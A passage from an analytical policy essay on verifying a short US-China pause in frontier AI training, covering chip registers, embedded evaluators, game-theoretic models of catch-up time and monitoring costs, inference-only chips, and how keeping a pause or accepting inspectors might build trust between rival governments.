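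Inspectors inside a company cannot see a secret project somewhere else. AI Frontiers proposes using sales records, satellite images and electricity data to find one, so whole-lab inspection depends on a good chip register. The register would have to cover more than two countries. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, which it used through a cloud service. An inspector in Moonshot's offices might find records of that work if the company kept them on its own systems, but could not examine the chips.

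The exposure of trade secrets may be an even bigger obstacle. AI Frontiers accepts that inspectors would learn a lot, but argues that rival states can already get most of it by hacking companies or bribing their employees. IFP agrees that well-resourced state actors can steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but wants to help companies protect them better. If that succeeds, inspection will reveal much more than spying could. American companies would also have more to lose, since IFP puts them about eight months ahead of Chinese ones. A Chinese inspector who learned their training methods could help China catch up sooner and make a later breakout more dangerous.

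Inspectors would also depend heavily on records the company produces. Managers acting on government orders could keep forbidden work off the monitored systems. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors might direct the company's own AI agents to search its files, but a company that wanted to cheat could tamper with those agents. An outside AI system would be safer, if both governments could agree on one.

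No country has tried whole-lab inspection with a rival. AI Frontiers compares it to American and Russian inspectors counting nuclear warheads, but a warhead is much easier to recognise than a forbidden research idea.

### Monitoring before restraint

Several plans would start with monitoring and add limits later. Scher and colleagues describe one possible sequence in which the United States and China would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI, start tracking chips and fund early verification research. In the second stage, officials would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would cover the systems' purpose and hardware and the location and capacity of data centres, but leave out model weights and algorithms. Each government would also notify the other before a major training run.

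The two governments take up limits only in the third stage, when they negotiate a ban on large training runs and test ways of verifying how chips are used. The full halt begins in the fourth. The remaining two stages cover work on the dangers of superintelligence during the halt and, eventually, the careful development of superintelligence. This sequence includes no short pause. Scher and colleagues call it a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it, but they note that arms control has usually developed in steps like these.

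Monitoring before pausing has drawbacks, which the same paper acknowledges. While governments exchange reports, the number of chips keeps growing, and countries may build secret facilities. Developers may also create models that are dangerous just to run. Pausing before the tools were ready would at least slow the development of such models.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, published on 28 July 2026, calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It does not yet call for any limits. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the tools were for slowing development if this ever became necessary, and that senior executives were among those who signed. IFP later counted more than 1,300 signatories. According to AI Frontiers,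 OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

The number of insiders asking for these tools suggests that companies would cooperate in building them without a pause. But the letter commits nobody to using them. IFP points out that the letter's request is vague enough to cover many policies, which may also explain why so many people could sign it.

Amodei set out a more specific plan in his September essay, with three steps:

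1. Each frontier AI company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the way the company trains them.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
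3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Amodei does not insist on this order, but he calls the first step the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. That step is modeled on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

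The first step has made some progress. Anthropic committed to it immediately, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. By November, embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, according to Amodei. He now wants legislation to include embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing, auditing, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

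This is the best available evidence that a company will open itself to close outside scrutiny without stopping its training. It is limited because Anthropic volunteered, and the evaluators are independent specialists from organisations such as METR, which tests AI models. Companies may welcome these evaluators because they do not work for a rival government, and might not give a Chinese official the same access.

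### What a pause might add

The tool most likely to need a pause is a legal reason for inspectors to have access. Within one country, no pause is necessary, because the government can pass a law or companies can volunteer. Between rival countries, an inspector needs the other government's permission, and that government has little reason to grant it without an agreed limit to check, which a pause would supply. However, in the second stage of Scher and colleagues' sequence, governments would share sensitive information before either accepts any limits. The United States and China have not tried either approach with AI.

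A pause would also give inspectors a simple rule to enforce. All frontier training would be banned, so they would not have to judge whether a particular training method was too dangerous. IFP's view that today's tools can support only blunt agreements lends this argument some technical support, though nobody has tested it in a real pause. The rule is simplest to enforce if companies switch off the chips they normally use for training. If companies use those chips to serve customers instead, inspectors must check whether the chips are really running inference, which is one of the problems current technology handles badly. Inspectors would get little practice at this check if the chips were off.

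Governments could make a baseline count of the world's chips without a pause, by ordering owners to declare their chips and restricting the chips' movement. Stopping training would not by itself make chips easier to find, and it would not stop factories from making more. At the rate Epoch expects, the total would grow by almost 60% in six months, so the count would soon be out of date unless governments also tracked new production. The only case for a pause here is that two governments may be more willing to share their counts if they have a deal to protect.

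Live tests of detection are easier to judge, because Lucid is already running adversarial tests and IFP has described how to run larger ones. A pause would add real data centres and governments that might want to cheat, but it would not automatically show how good the inspectors were. If they found no violations in six months, nobody might have cheated, or the inspectors might have missed it. To tell the difference, both governments would have to plant some violations deliberately, as IFP's competition would. Doing this during a pause might be valuable, but it could also be done in a working data centre if its owner agreed.

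AI Frontiers expects a slowdown to free resources for safety work, and some of these could go to verification. A lot of compute would be available, since IFP says leading companies use more of it to develop new models than to serve the public. But verification researchers need perhaps tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware, a tiny share of the total. Freed engineers might matter more, because only about 50 people work in the field. Moving even 100 engineers to verification for six months would triple the field's size, although many would need most of that time to learn the work. Companies could just as easily have the freed engineers improve products or prepare the next training run, and there is no evidence yet about which they would choose under an agreed pause.

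Finally, a pause sets a deadline. Officials who must send inspectors on a certain day have to settle questions they might otherwise discuss for years. This argument is plausible but unproven. A deadline can also lead governments to accept whatever is ready, including weak equipment they later find hard to replace. Legislation or a scheduled round of talks could create a deadline too, although missing it would probably have milder consequences than missing the start of a pause.

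### A six-month pause, month by month

In this invented example, the United States and China agree to stop all frontier training for six months. They have prepared as Scher and colleagues recommend, so each government already knows where its clusters of more than 1,000 H100s are, has trained some inspectors and has set up secure sites for relocated chips. The registration dates below come from their proposal. The rest is guesswork, meant only to show what might fit into six months.

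| Month | What the two governments do | What they have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100s on day 1 and those above 1,000 by day 10. Inspectors enter the leading AI companies. | Inspectors at the largest sites |
| 2 | Compare owners' declarations with chip companies' sales records. Inspectors learn to read company logs. | A list of missing chips and unexplained records |
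| 3 | Plant a few small violations at declared sites without telling the inspectors. | A first measure of how many violations inspectors notice |
| 4 | Register clusters above 100 H100s by day 100 and submit full chip registers by day 120. | A shared register that still misses many small clusters |
| 5 | Correct the faults that the first test revealed, then repeat it. Chipmakers release basic location-tracking firmware. | Better inspection methods and weak location checks |
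| 6 | Decide whether inspectors stay and whether owners must keep reporting after training resumes. | Either a continuing system or a set of old records |

If the pause began in January, then by the end of June the two governments could have a working register of larger clusters and inspectors who had practised on real sites. They might also have settled one or two disputes. Weak location checks could be working on chips whose owners had accepted the new firmware.

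They would not have registered all the clusters between 16 and 100 H100s. Given the lead times in *What would a long halt need in order to be enforced?*, reliable monitoring of busy data centres would probably be unfinished too, and chips that can resist tampering by a determined government would be years away. Inspectors might have learned something about how to check research inside known companies, but they would still have no dependable way to find a small secret team.

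Even the register would be largely untested, because its first update would not be due until day 210, about four weeks after the pause ends.

The example also depends on preparation, because governments that had done none could easily spend the first two or three months hiring inspectors, agreeing on what they may see, and arguing about which sites count as data centres. Much of the work in the table could begin before a pause. While AI training continued, each government could compare its own companies' declarations with sales records, train its inspectors, and plant test violations in its own data centres. Sending inspectors into the other country is the main thing a government could not do alone.

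## Why might a short pause hold when a long one would not?

A short pause might hold even with weak verification, because anyone who cheated would have too little time to gain much. But one participant in the 2023 debate about a pause objected that nobody could monitor an immediate temporary pause, much less enforce it. If that is right, the argument for building verification during a pause is circular, because governments would need the tools before they could start the pause that is supposed to produce them.

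The Center for American Progress (2026), a US think tank, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a blunter version of this objection when he rejected a pause on 8 September. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Both objections assume that a country could cheat, or simply carry on, and win before anyone responded. That depends on how far behind the country starts and how long the pause lasts.

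### Breakout time

In arms control, breakout time is how long a country would need to get from what a treaty allows to a usable weapon. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited uranium enrichment so that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb. Inspectors could take some time to notice a violation, as long as other governments could still act before the year was over.

In an AI pause, the equivalent is catch-up time, the time a cheat needs to reach the paused leader's level. The leader has slightly less time than this to detect the cheating, because it also needs time to restart. If catch-up takes 12 months and restarting takes 2, the leader has 10 months to detect it.

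The limits on Iran's enrichment equipment kept its breakout time roughly constant. But chip factories may keep working during an AI pause, so a cheat who starts in the second year would have more chips than one who starts in the first.

### How long would a rival need to catch up?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models this problem with two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The leader stops developing more capable AI, and the follower secretly continues.

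The follower progresses in two ways. Its own research closes a certain amount of the gap each month. It also copies what the leader has already discovered, which Gan calls diffusion, and this closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. Copying is therefore fast at first and slows down as the follower runs out of things to copy. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

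ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*,

where *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and *u* is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops.

A follower that copied nothing would need six months to cover a six-month lead, while one that gets about 80% of its progress from copying the leader would need 12. The leader therefore has more time to respond when the follower depends on copying it.

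Gan assumed the 12 months, taking the figure from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The group estimated that American companies are four to eight months ahead, but that China would take about a year to catch up if those companies halted. It expected catching up to take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. Both estimates are judgments. Nobody has measured the 80% either; Gan inferred it by working out how much copying would make the two estimates consistent.

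If the estimate is roughly right, Bessent's objection is too strong for a short pause. In this model, the United States could stop alone for almost 12 months before China overtook it, even if China raced openly. Gan's equations imply that a follower racing for six months against a halted leader would close about 60% of the gap. An American government might reasonably refuse to give up that much of its lead, but the United States would still be ahead when it restarted after six months.

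### The condition for a safe restart

Gan states what the leader needs in one line. If the follower breaks out, the leader restarts with some of its lead intact when

min{*D* + *ℓ*, *R*} < *T*.

Here *D* is how long the leader takes to detect the breakout, *ℓ* is how long it then takes to restart, *R* is the time left in the pause, and *T* is how long the follower takes to catch up. The notation min{ } means the smaller of the two quantities inside it. The leader is safe if it can detect the breakout and restart before the follower catches up. It is also safe if the pause ends before then, because it will restart on schedule whether or not it has noticed the breakout.

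Catch-up time falls during the pause because compute keeps growing. Gan assumes that a country's compute doubles every six months and its research capacity every year. The gap between the two countries stays the same as long as both comply, but a secret programme that starts later closes it faster. The table compares Gan's catch-up times with the time left in pauses of different lengths.

| Months since the pause began | Catch-up time (months) | Left in a 6-month pause | Left in a 12-month pause | Left in a 24-month pause |
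|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| 12 | 8.61 | – | 0 | 12 |
| 18 | 7.10 | – | – | 6 |
| 24 | 5.74 | – | – | 0 |

A six-month pause meets the condition on every date, even if the leader detects nothing. A 12-month pause is borderline on its first day and meets the condition after that. With these numbers, the longest pause that needs no detection is just under a year.

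By contrast, a 24-month pause still has a year to run at month 12, and a follower that breaks out then needs only 8.61 months to overtake the leader. The leader has to detect the breakout and restart within that time. Detection after ten months, which would be soon enough for a breakout at the start of the pause, would be too late for one at month 12. From about month 17, the scheduled end again comes soon enough to protect the leader.

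The claim that a six-month pause is safe without inspectors is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but it creates a problem for the wider argument. If the claim is true, the two governments have less reason to admit inspectors. They would have to want inspections as preparation for a longer halt and write them into the agreement.

The condition is also modest, since it is met if the leader is still ahead when it restarts, even if the follower cheated throughout and closed most of the gap. If the leader never detected the cheating, it might enter a second pause with a much smaller lead than it believed.

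But being overtaken may not be a disaster. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower secretly advances for 36 months while the leader waits. The follower passes the leader's frozen models, but after restarting, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. Once the follower is in front, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed. Gan's condition therefore matters most if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it for an attack.

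### If the leader cheats, or the rivals are closer

So far, the cheater has been the country that is behind. A Chinese government would worry about an American breakout, which the condition does not cover because the United States has nobody to catch up with. Cheating would extend the American lead, and China would have to decide how large a lead it could accept.

Gan assumes that China would have 12 months to respond, and does not derive this figure from the model. If the figure is right, a six-month pause is safe for China too. But if six months of American progress at full speed were enough to settle the contest, China would have no margin from the first day of a six-month pause. It would then have good reason to demand inspections even during a short pause, which would suit those who want a pause in order to get inspections.

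The result also depends on the follower having less compute than the leader. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and relied on its own research, it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, so a six-month pause would no longer be safe without detection. An intermediate follower, which gets 41% of its initial progress from copying, would need 7.6 months to close the gap.

China is probably far behind the United States in computing hardware. Fithian told Nautilus that the whole country has less of it than OpenAI alone. This favours pausing early, because the longest pause that can hold without a way to detect violations gets shorter as China acquires more chips.

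### How much monitoring would a longer pause need?

Once the time left exceeds catch-up time, as it does for most of a 24-month pause, the scheduled end no longer protects the leader. The agreement then depends on monitoring good enough to discourage cheating and cheap enough for both governments to accept. Gan analyses this as a game, using the following values for each country:

- 2.5 if both comply, written *C*;
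- 3.2 for a breakout that nobody answers, written *B*;
- 1.0 for an open race, written *A*;
- 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances.

In a short calculation, each country values survival at 1 and control of the future at 4. It expects the two countries to share control equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if both advance.

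Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does. With monitoring, a breakout is a gamble. A cheat that escapes notice gets 3.2. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts, and the cheat is back in an open race worth 1.0. Let *m* be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of findings per month when somebody is cheating, and let *w* be the response window. The chance of catching the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

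*m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*, where *ξ* = ln[(*B* − *A*)/(*C* − *A*)].

The parameter *ξ* measures how tempting a breakout is. With Gan's values, it equals ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. A shorter window requires more monitoring because inspectors have less time to find anything.

The cost of monitoring sets an upper limit. Each country gains *C* − *A* = 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and will not spend more than that on inspections. If each unit of *m* costs *η*, the most that either will accept is (*C* − *A*)/*η*. Gan sets *η* at 27, which gives 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings per month. An agreement is possible only when

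*ξ*/*w* ≤ (*C* − *A*)/*η*.

At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months, so deterrence requires a monitoring level of 0.383/12, or 0.0319, which is well below the most either country will accept. The required level rises to 0.0539 at month 18, just under that limit, and to 0.0667 at month 24, which is above it. It reaches the limit when the window is 6.89 months long, and catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but its burden would outweigh the benefits of cooperation.

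The pause requires surprisingly little monitoring. At the start, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time, because a country caught cheating loses a great deal. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% would take an *m* of about 0.19 on the first day, roughly three and a half times the most that either side would accept. The monitoring in this example would not satisfy a government that considers even one successful breakout unacceptable.

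### What would six months of building be worth?

The cost of monitoring and the time a country needs to restart both strongly affect how long an agreement can last. The table gives the last month in which, according to Gan, cooperation is possible in a planned 36-month pause.

| Cost of monitoring | Restart is immediate | Restart takes one month | Restart takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
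| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double the baseline | Never | Never | Never |

These results give a rough estimate of how much a short first pause could help. Suppose governments pause for six months and then go directly into a longer halt. If the cost of monitoring has not fallen by then, 12.9 of the original 18.9 months remain. If a working chip register and practised inspectors have halved that cost, 25.8 of 31.8 months remain. The 25.8-month figure is probably too low for a halt with no fixed end, because the approaching end of the 36-month pause, not the cost of monitoring, takes the agreement outside the game at month 31.8.

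Chip stocks also grow during the first six-month pause, so catch-up time has already fallen from 12 months to 10.25 by its end. To make up for those six months, the pause would have to keep cooperation possible until month 24.9, when catch-up time is about 5.5 months. In Gan's formula, the required window is proportional to the cost of monitoring, so that cost would have to fall by about a fifth. This looks achievable if most of the initial expense is in finding chips and training inspectors, but nobody has estimated how much doing that work would change the cost of monitoring.

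If governments could halve the cost without pausing, they could start the long halt with all 31.8 months available.

Practice in responding may be as valuable as cheaper inspections. At the baseline cost, cutting the time needed to restart from two months to zero adds eight months. A government could do some of this practice alone by planning which training runs to resume and who would give the order.

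Most supporters expect companies to resume training between the first pause and any later halt. Catch-up time in the later halt would then depend on the lead the leader had when it next stopped, so it could not be found simply by subtracting six months from the catch-up time at the first pause. When Gan simulates an open race from the start, catch-up time never drops below 9.9 months. He does not simulate a race after a pause, or a second pause, so the 12.9 and 25.8 months apply only to a first pause that leads directly into a long one.

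### How far to trust the model

The claim that growing compute shortens the response window is more reliable than any of the dates. Gan proves that catch-up time keeps falling during a compliant pause as long as the follower's research capacity grows. The dates depend on values Gan chose for illustration. He acknowledges that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and the monitoring cost of 27 is also invented.

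Some modest changes in the assumptions greatly shift when cooperation ends. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends at month 10.9. If the United States would win 55% of the control in an open race, China gains less from the agreement and is more tempted to cheat, so cooperation ends at month 10.8. If China's window shrinks in the same way as America's, instead of staying at 12 months, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

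The assumed risks matter even more. Gan's main simulation of AI development gives an 80% chance of catastrophe in an open race, compared with 40% in the game. At 80%, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible and no amount of monitoring could deter a breakout. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research during the pause has made racing less deadly. Cooperation is then possible until month 10.4.

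A first pause of six months would fall entirely within the period when the threat is empty, so it would have to rely on its scheduled end and on the leader restarting that day. If the leader were too frightened to restart, the fixed end date would not protect the pause.

Gan also suggests that an agreement could last longer if both countries commit to the same safety research and inspectors can verify it, because cooperating becomes more attractive and cheating less so. In the example, this moves the limit from month 18.9 to month 25.5. However, inspectors would have more to check, and Gan finds that the benefit disappears if the cost of monitoring rises by more than 27%.

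The game leaves out false alarms and assumes that inspectors always report truthfully. It counts the money spent on monitoring but not the secrets that inspections expose, which are relevant to *Does keeping a short pause create trust between rivals?* It also covers only one round of decisions, although countries that expected to renew an agreement might have more reason to keep it. Even when cooperation is possible, racing remains an equilibrium: if each side expects the other to race, neither gains by pausing alone. Gan therefore identifies conditions under which an agreement could work, but does not predict that governments would make one.

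This is also a single paper, from November 2026, and the author used AI software to derive and check some of the algebra and to write the code. He starts from a future point when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. AI Futures Project members' median dates for a similar milestone range from 2027 to 2030. A pause before that point would happen under different conditions, perhaps with slower research on both sides.

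*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) provides some independent support for the importance of detection. It models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, either racing or a slower pace can be stable, and when the danger is high enough, only the slower pace is. If firms can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before releasing them, the slower pace becomes harder to sustain. The model is about companies, and about pacing instead of a complete stop, but a delay in seeing what a rival has built makes a pause harder to sustain in a similar way.

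### Growing chip stocks and the end of a pause

Growing compute also causes the overhang that participants in the 2023 debate worried about. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an earlier paper by Gan, estimates its effect for a single lab with no rivals. The lab makes up part of the delay after the pause, and waiting carries some risk because existing models are still in use.

In that paper's scenario, a 12-month pause at the very start is clearly worthwhile. It adds about 0.03 to the cumulative hazard (a running total of the risk of catastrophe) while the lab waits, and removes about 0.20 later. Later pauses are less favorable because more capable models are more dangerous to keep running, and a pause that begins after month 12.8 increases total risk. The case for an early pause assumes that the danger of developing new models rises in proportion to the speed of progress.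 If it rises faster than that, the rush after a pause could do more harm than the pause prevented.

The AI Futures Project worries about the same rush after an international agreement, and compares the unused compute to "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, both countries could put years of accumulated chips into training at once. The group's Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction" to prevent such a rush. The countries would accumulate far fewer chips in six months than in several years, but on Gan's assumption each would still double its compute.

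Switching chips off would not prevent this build-up, though the same group says rival countries that paused without preparation might have to shut down most of their AI chips for a while. The group thinks the United States could pause its own companies almost immediately, for example by making them use all their compute to serve customers.

### The hardwired pause

The ten-year "hardwired pause" that Fithian, Holliday and their colleagues proposed in October 2026 is meant to remove the cause of this problem. Chipmakers would stop producing AI chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Holliday told Nautilus that training a model requires certain operations that running one does not, and that an inference-only chip would restrict those operations. A company could buy any number of these chips and still be unable to train a new model efficiently. Manufacturers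 could also design the chips to run only models that had passed safety tests.

In Gan's terms, this would stop the growth in research capacity that shortens the response window. Governments would gradually withdraw existing training chips as inference-only replacements arrived. The stock available to a cheat would shrink, and catch-up time might even start to lengthen.

The plan relies on the small number of companies that supply advanced chipmaking. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday point out in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English, that an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine would be difficult to smuggle because shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Fithian says that China can build the next-best type of machine but still needs some foreign components.

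The proposal would not make an initial six-month pause easier. Designing and producing the new chips would take time, and Fithian says governments need a plan for the existing ones in the meantime. That means a chip register and workload verification, as in other plans. He admits that the verification tools are still in development, but argues that they do not have to be perfect, because cheating would require a lot of hardware for a long time. The first months of a ten-year halt would therefore look much like a short pause, with the same weak tools and the same reliance on catch-up being slow.

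A short pause could, however, test the part of the plan that matters most for the response window. The two governments could order factories to stop making training-capable chips on the first day, without waiting for a replacement, and send inspectors to check whether they have stopped. This would cost the chip industry a lot of money, and none of the pauses discussed so far would require such a shutdown. But if production continues during a short pause, the governments will learn little about whether they could stop it for ten years.

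Eichengreen and colleagues say the halt could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. In Mint, they warn that today's leading developers could become protected monopolies. They would allow some chips capable of training AI in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use them openly for declared work.

They also argue that governments would be less tempted to cheat if they expected to deal with each other repeatedly, because cheating for a quick gain could lose them the benefits of later cooperation. This reasoning applies better to a ten-year halt than to a single six-month pause. If the pause had a fixed end and nothing was planned afterwards, a country that cheated in the last month would have little future cooperation to lose.

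Inference-only hardware already exists on a small scale. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the HC1, a chip from the Toronto startup Taalas with one finished AI model permanently etched into its circuits. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, has eight billion parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards. Taalas claims the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, but nobody has published an independent test. The chip can still load small add-ons that adjust the model's behaviour.

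Chips with an AI model etched into the silicon have struggled commercially because developers replace their best models so often. A long halt would remove that problem, since an approved model would stay in use for years. Nobody has yet shown that a manufacturer could make such a chip for a frontier model.

AI would not stay at a fixed level even if the world had only inference chips. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how developers can get better results from an existing model by spending more compute each time they use it. They can have it reason for longer, try a problem many times, or work as an agent with tools. As inference-only chips accumulated, approved models would probably become more useful, and perhaps more dangerous, without new training.

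Those models might also help with forbidden research into better algorithms. Scher warns that checks on how people use a model work only on monitored chips. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, governments could be highly confident in these checks only if they had found virtually every relevant cluster. A hardwired pause would stop a secret project from buying new training chips, but the project could keep using any that inspectors had missed.

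## Does keeping a short pause create trust between rivals?

Keeping a short pause would probably create only a little trust, because a government that planned to cheat on a later halt would have good reason to keep the short pause anyway. A government that let a rival's inspectors into its AI companies would reveal more about its intentions, but could also expose its secrets.

Trust here means one government's estimate of how likely the other is to keep an agreement it could gain by breaking. A reliable government would usually keep such an agreement, while an unreliable one keeps agreements mainly when it would gain little by cheating. Neither government can directly observe which kind the other is, so each has to judge by the other's actions.

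### Starting small

Economist Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) models partnerships in which neither partner knows whether the other means to cooperate or to betray it. The amount at stake can change over time. If it starts low enough, two well-meaning partners can begin cooperating even if each is very pessimistic about the other, because an early betrayal does little harm. The stakes then rise as the partnership continues.

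But the stakes must not rise too quickly. A borrower who plans to disappear with $1,000 will repay a first loan of $10. To expose him early, the lender has to raise the loans slowly enough that stealing the current one sometimes looks better than waiting for the next.

If a six-month pause were followed by a ten-year halt, an unreliable government could gain far more by cheating in the third year of the halt than in the third month of the pause, so it would comply with the pause and wait to cheat. Watson's reasoning supports a series of pauses that lengthen gradually, perhaps from six months to one year and then two. Each would be a harder test than the last, though the longer ones would also need better monitoring.

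### Costly signals and unilateral concessions

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that a state can convince a suspicious rival that it is trustworthy by sending a costly signal, an action that an untrustworthy state would be reluctant to take. Kydd applied this idea to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. A leader planning to attack Western Europe would have wanted to keep those troops.

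A signal of trustworthiness has to involve enough sacrifice to deter an untrustworthy state but be safe enough for a trustworthy one to risk. A short pause is easily safe enough, but it may involve so little sacrifice that an untrustworthy state would keep it too. Keeping the pause would then reveal little about what a government would give up later.

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, proposed a way for rivals to start reducing tension without an agreement. He recommended in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) that one side announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule and invite the other to reciprocate. If the rival does, the next concession can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side responds firmly but in proportion. The first side keeps enough weapons throughout to defend itself. Osgood called this strategy graduated and reciprocated initiatives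 in tension reduction, or GRIT.

Applied to AI, GRIT might begin with the United States inviting Chinese inspectors to count the chips in one commercial data centre and asking for a similar visit in China. This would risk much less than stopping all frontier training. If China agreed, that might also be better evidence of goodwill than compliance with a treaty, because China would have been free to do nothing.

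Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher at Deakin University, would start with even safer steps. His essay *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that a pause fails as soon as one side suspects the other of defecting. He prefers rules that benefit each country whatever its rival does, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force and keeping a crisis line open. He expects that each time both countries follow such a rule, they will add to a "thin track record" that could support deeper cooperation.

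Keeping a short pause might give rivals too little evidence to trust each other. If reliable and unreliable governments would both follow a rule out of self-interest, a rival cannot tell them apart by whether they follow it. Officials would still get to know each other and learn how the other side makes decisions, which could make later negotiations easier.

### How much does compliance reveal?

Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, makes the problem more precise. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing is reliable, and that a reliable government would keep a short pause 95% of the time. (It might fail the other 5% because a company disobeys or officials misread the rules.) Let *c* be the chance that an unreliable government would keep the pause. If Beijing keeps it, the probability that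 it is reliable becomes

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × *c*).

If cheating would gain little, *c* might be 0.80, and the probability would rise from 0.50 to only 0.54. If cheating were more tempting and *c* were 0.40, the probability would rise to 0.70. The pause is therefore most informative when an unreliable government would be most likely to break it. This conflicts with the argument that a short pause is supposed to hold under weak verification because a cheat has too little time to gain much.

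A violation would change Washington's opinion much more than compliance would. With *c* at 0.80, a breach would lower the probability that Beijing is reliable from 0.50 to 0.20. Most pauses would raise trust slightly, but a few would reduce it sharply. That loss of trust could also be undeserved, if a single company broke the rules without its government's knowledge.

The calculation assumes that Washington can tell whether Beijing complied. In practice, Washington would know only whether inspectors had found a violation. In Gan's model of a longer pause, discussed in *Why might a short pause hold when a long one would not?*, inspectors needed only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. At that rate, and with *c* at 0.40, an unreliable government would still appear to comply about 81% of the time. A clean record would then raise the probability only to 0.55, instead of 0.70. If inspectors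 had no chance of detecting a violation, Washington would learn nothing from a clean record.

Repeating the pause would build trust slowly. If each pause were an independent test with *c* at 0.80, Beijing would have to keep 13 of them before Washington could be 90% sure it was reliable. With *c* at 0.40, three would be enough. The real numbers would probably be higher because the tests are not independent. A government that keeps one pause in order to cheat later will probably keep the next one for the same reason.

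How sure Washington needs to be before joining a long halt depends on the stakes. If a successful breakout by Beijing would hurt Washington three times as much as a kept halt would help it, Washington should join only if it is at least 75% confident that Beijing will comply. A short pause that raised its confidence to 54% would leave it far below that threshold.

### Accepting inspectors as a signal

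Accepting intrusive inspection may be better evidence of a government's reliability than stopping training is. A government with a secret project has a particular reason to refuse, because inspectors might find the project or someone who knows about it. A reliable government has less to hide, though it might also refuse, to protect its companies' methods or its military work.

The table adds this choice to the example. The probabilities for inspection are guesses too.

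| What Washington learns about Beijing | Chance if Beijing is reliable | Chance if it is unreliable | Updated probability that it is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps a pause when cheating gains little | 95% | 80% | 0.54 |
| It keeps a pause when cheating is tempting | 95% | 40% | 0.70 |
| It accepts intrusive inspection | 60% | 15% | 0.80 |
| It refuses intrusive inspection | 40% | 85% | 0.32 |

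On these numbers, agreeing to inspection is better evidence than keeping a pause, even one that is tempting to break. It also comes earlier, because Washington would learn during the negotiations whether Beijing agrees.

The result depends heavily on the 15% chance that an unreliable government would accept inspectors. Such a government might accept because it was confident of hiding its project somewhere else, or because it wanted to send its own inspectors into the more advanced American companies. If the chance were 45%, acceptance would raise the probability that the government is reliable only to 0.57.

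American acceptance would probably be a stronger signal than Chinese acceptance, because American companies have more secrets to lose. Trump has indicated that he does not want to send that signal. After the September summit, he told reporters that the United States led China by at least a year, according to CBS News, and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

### Transparency and security

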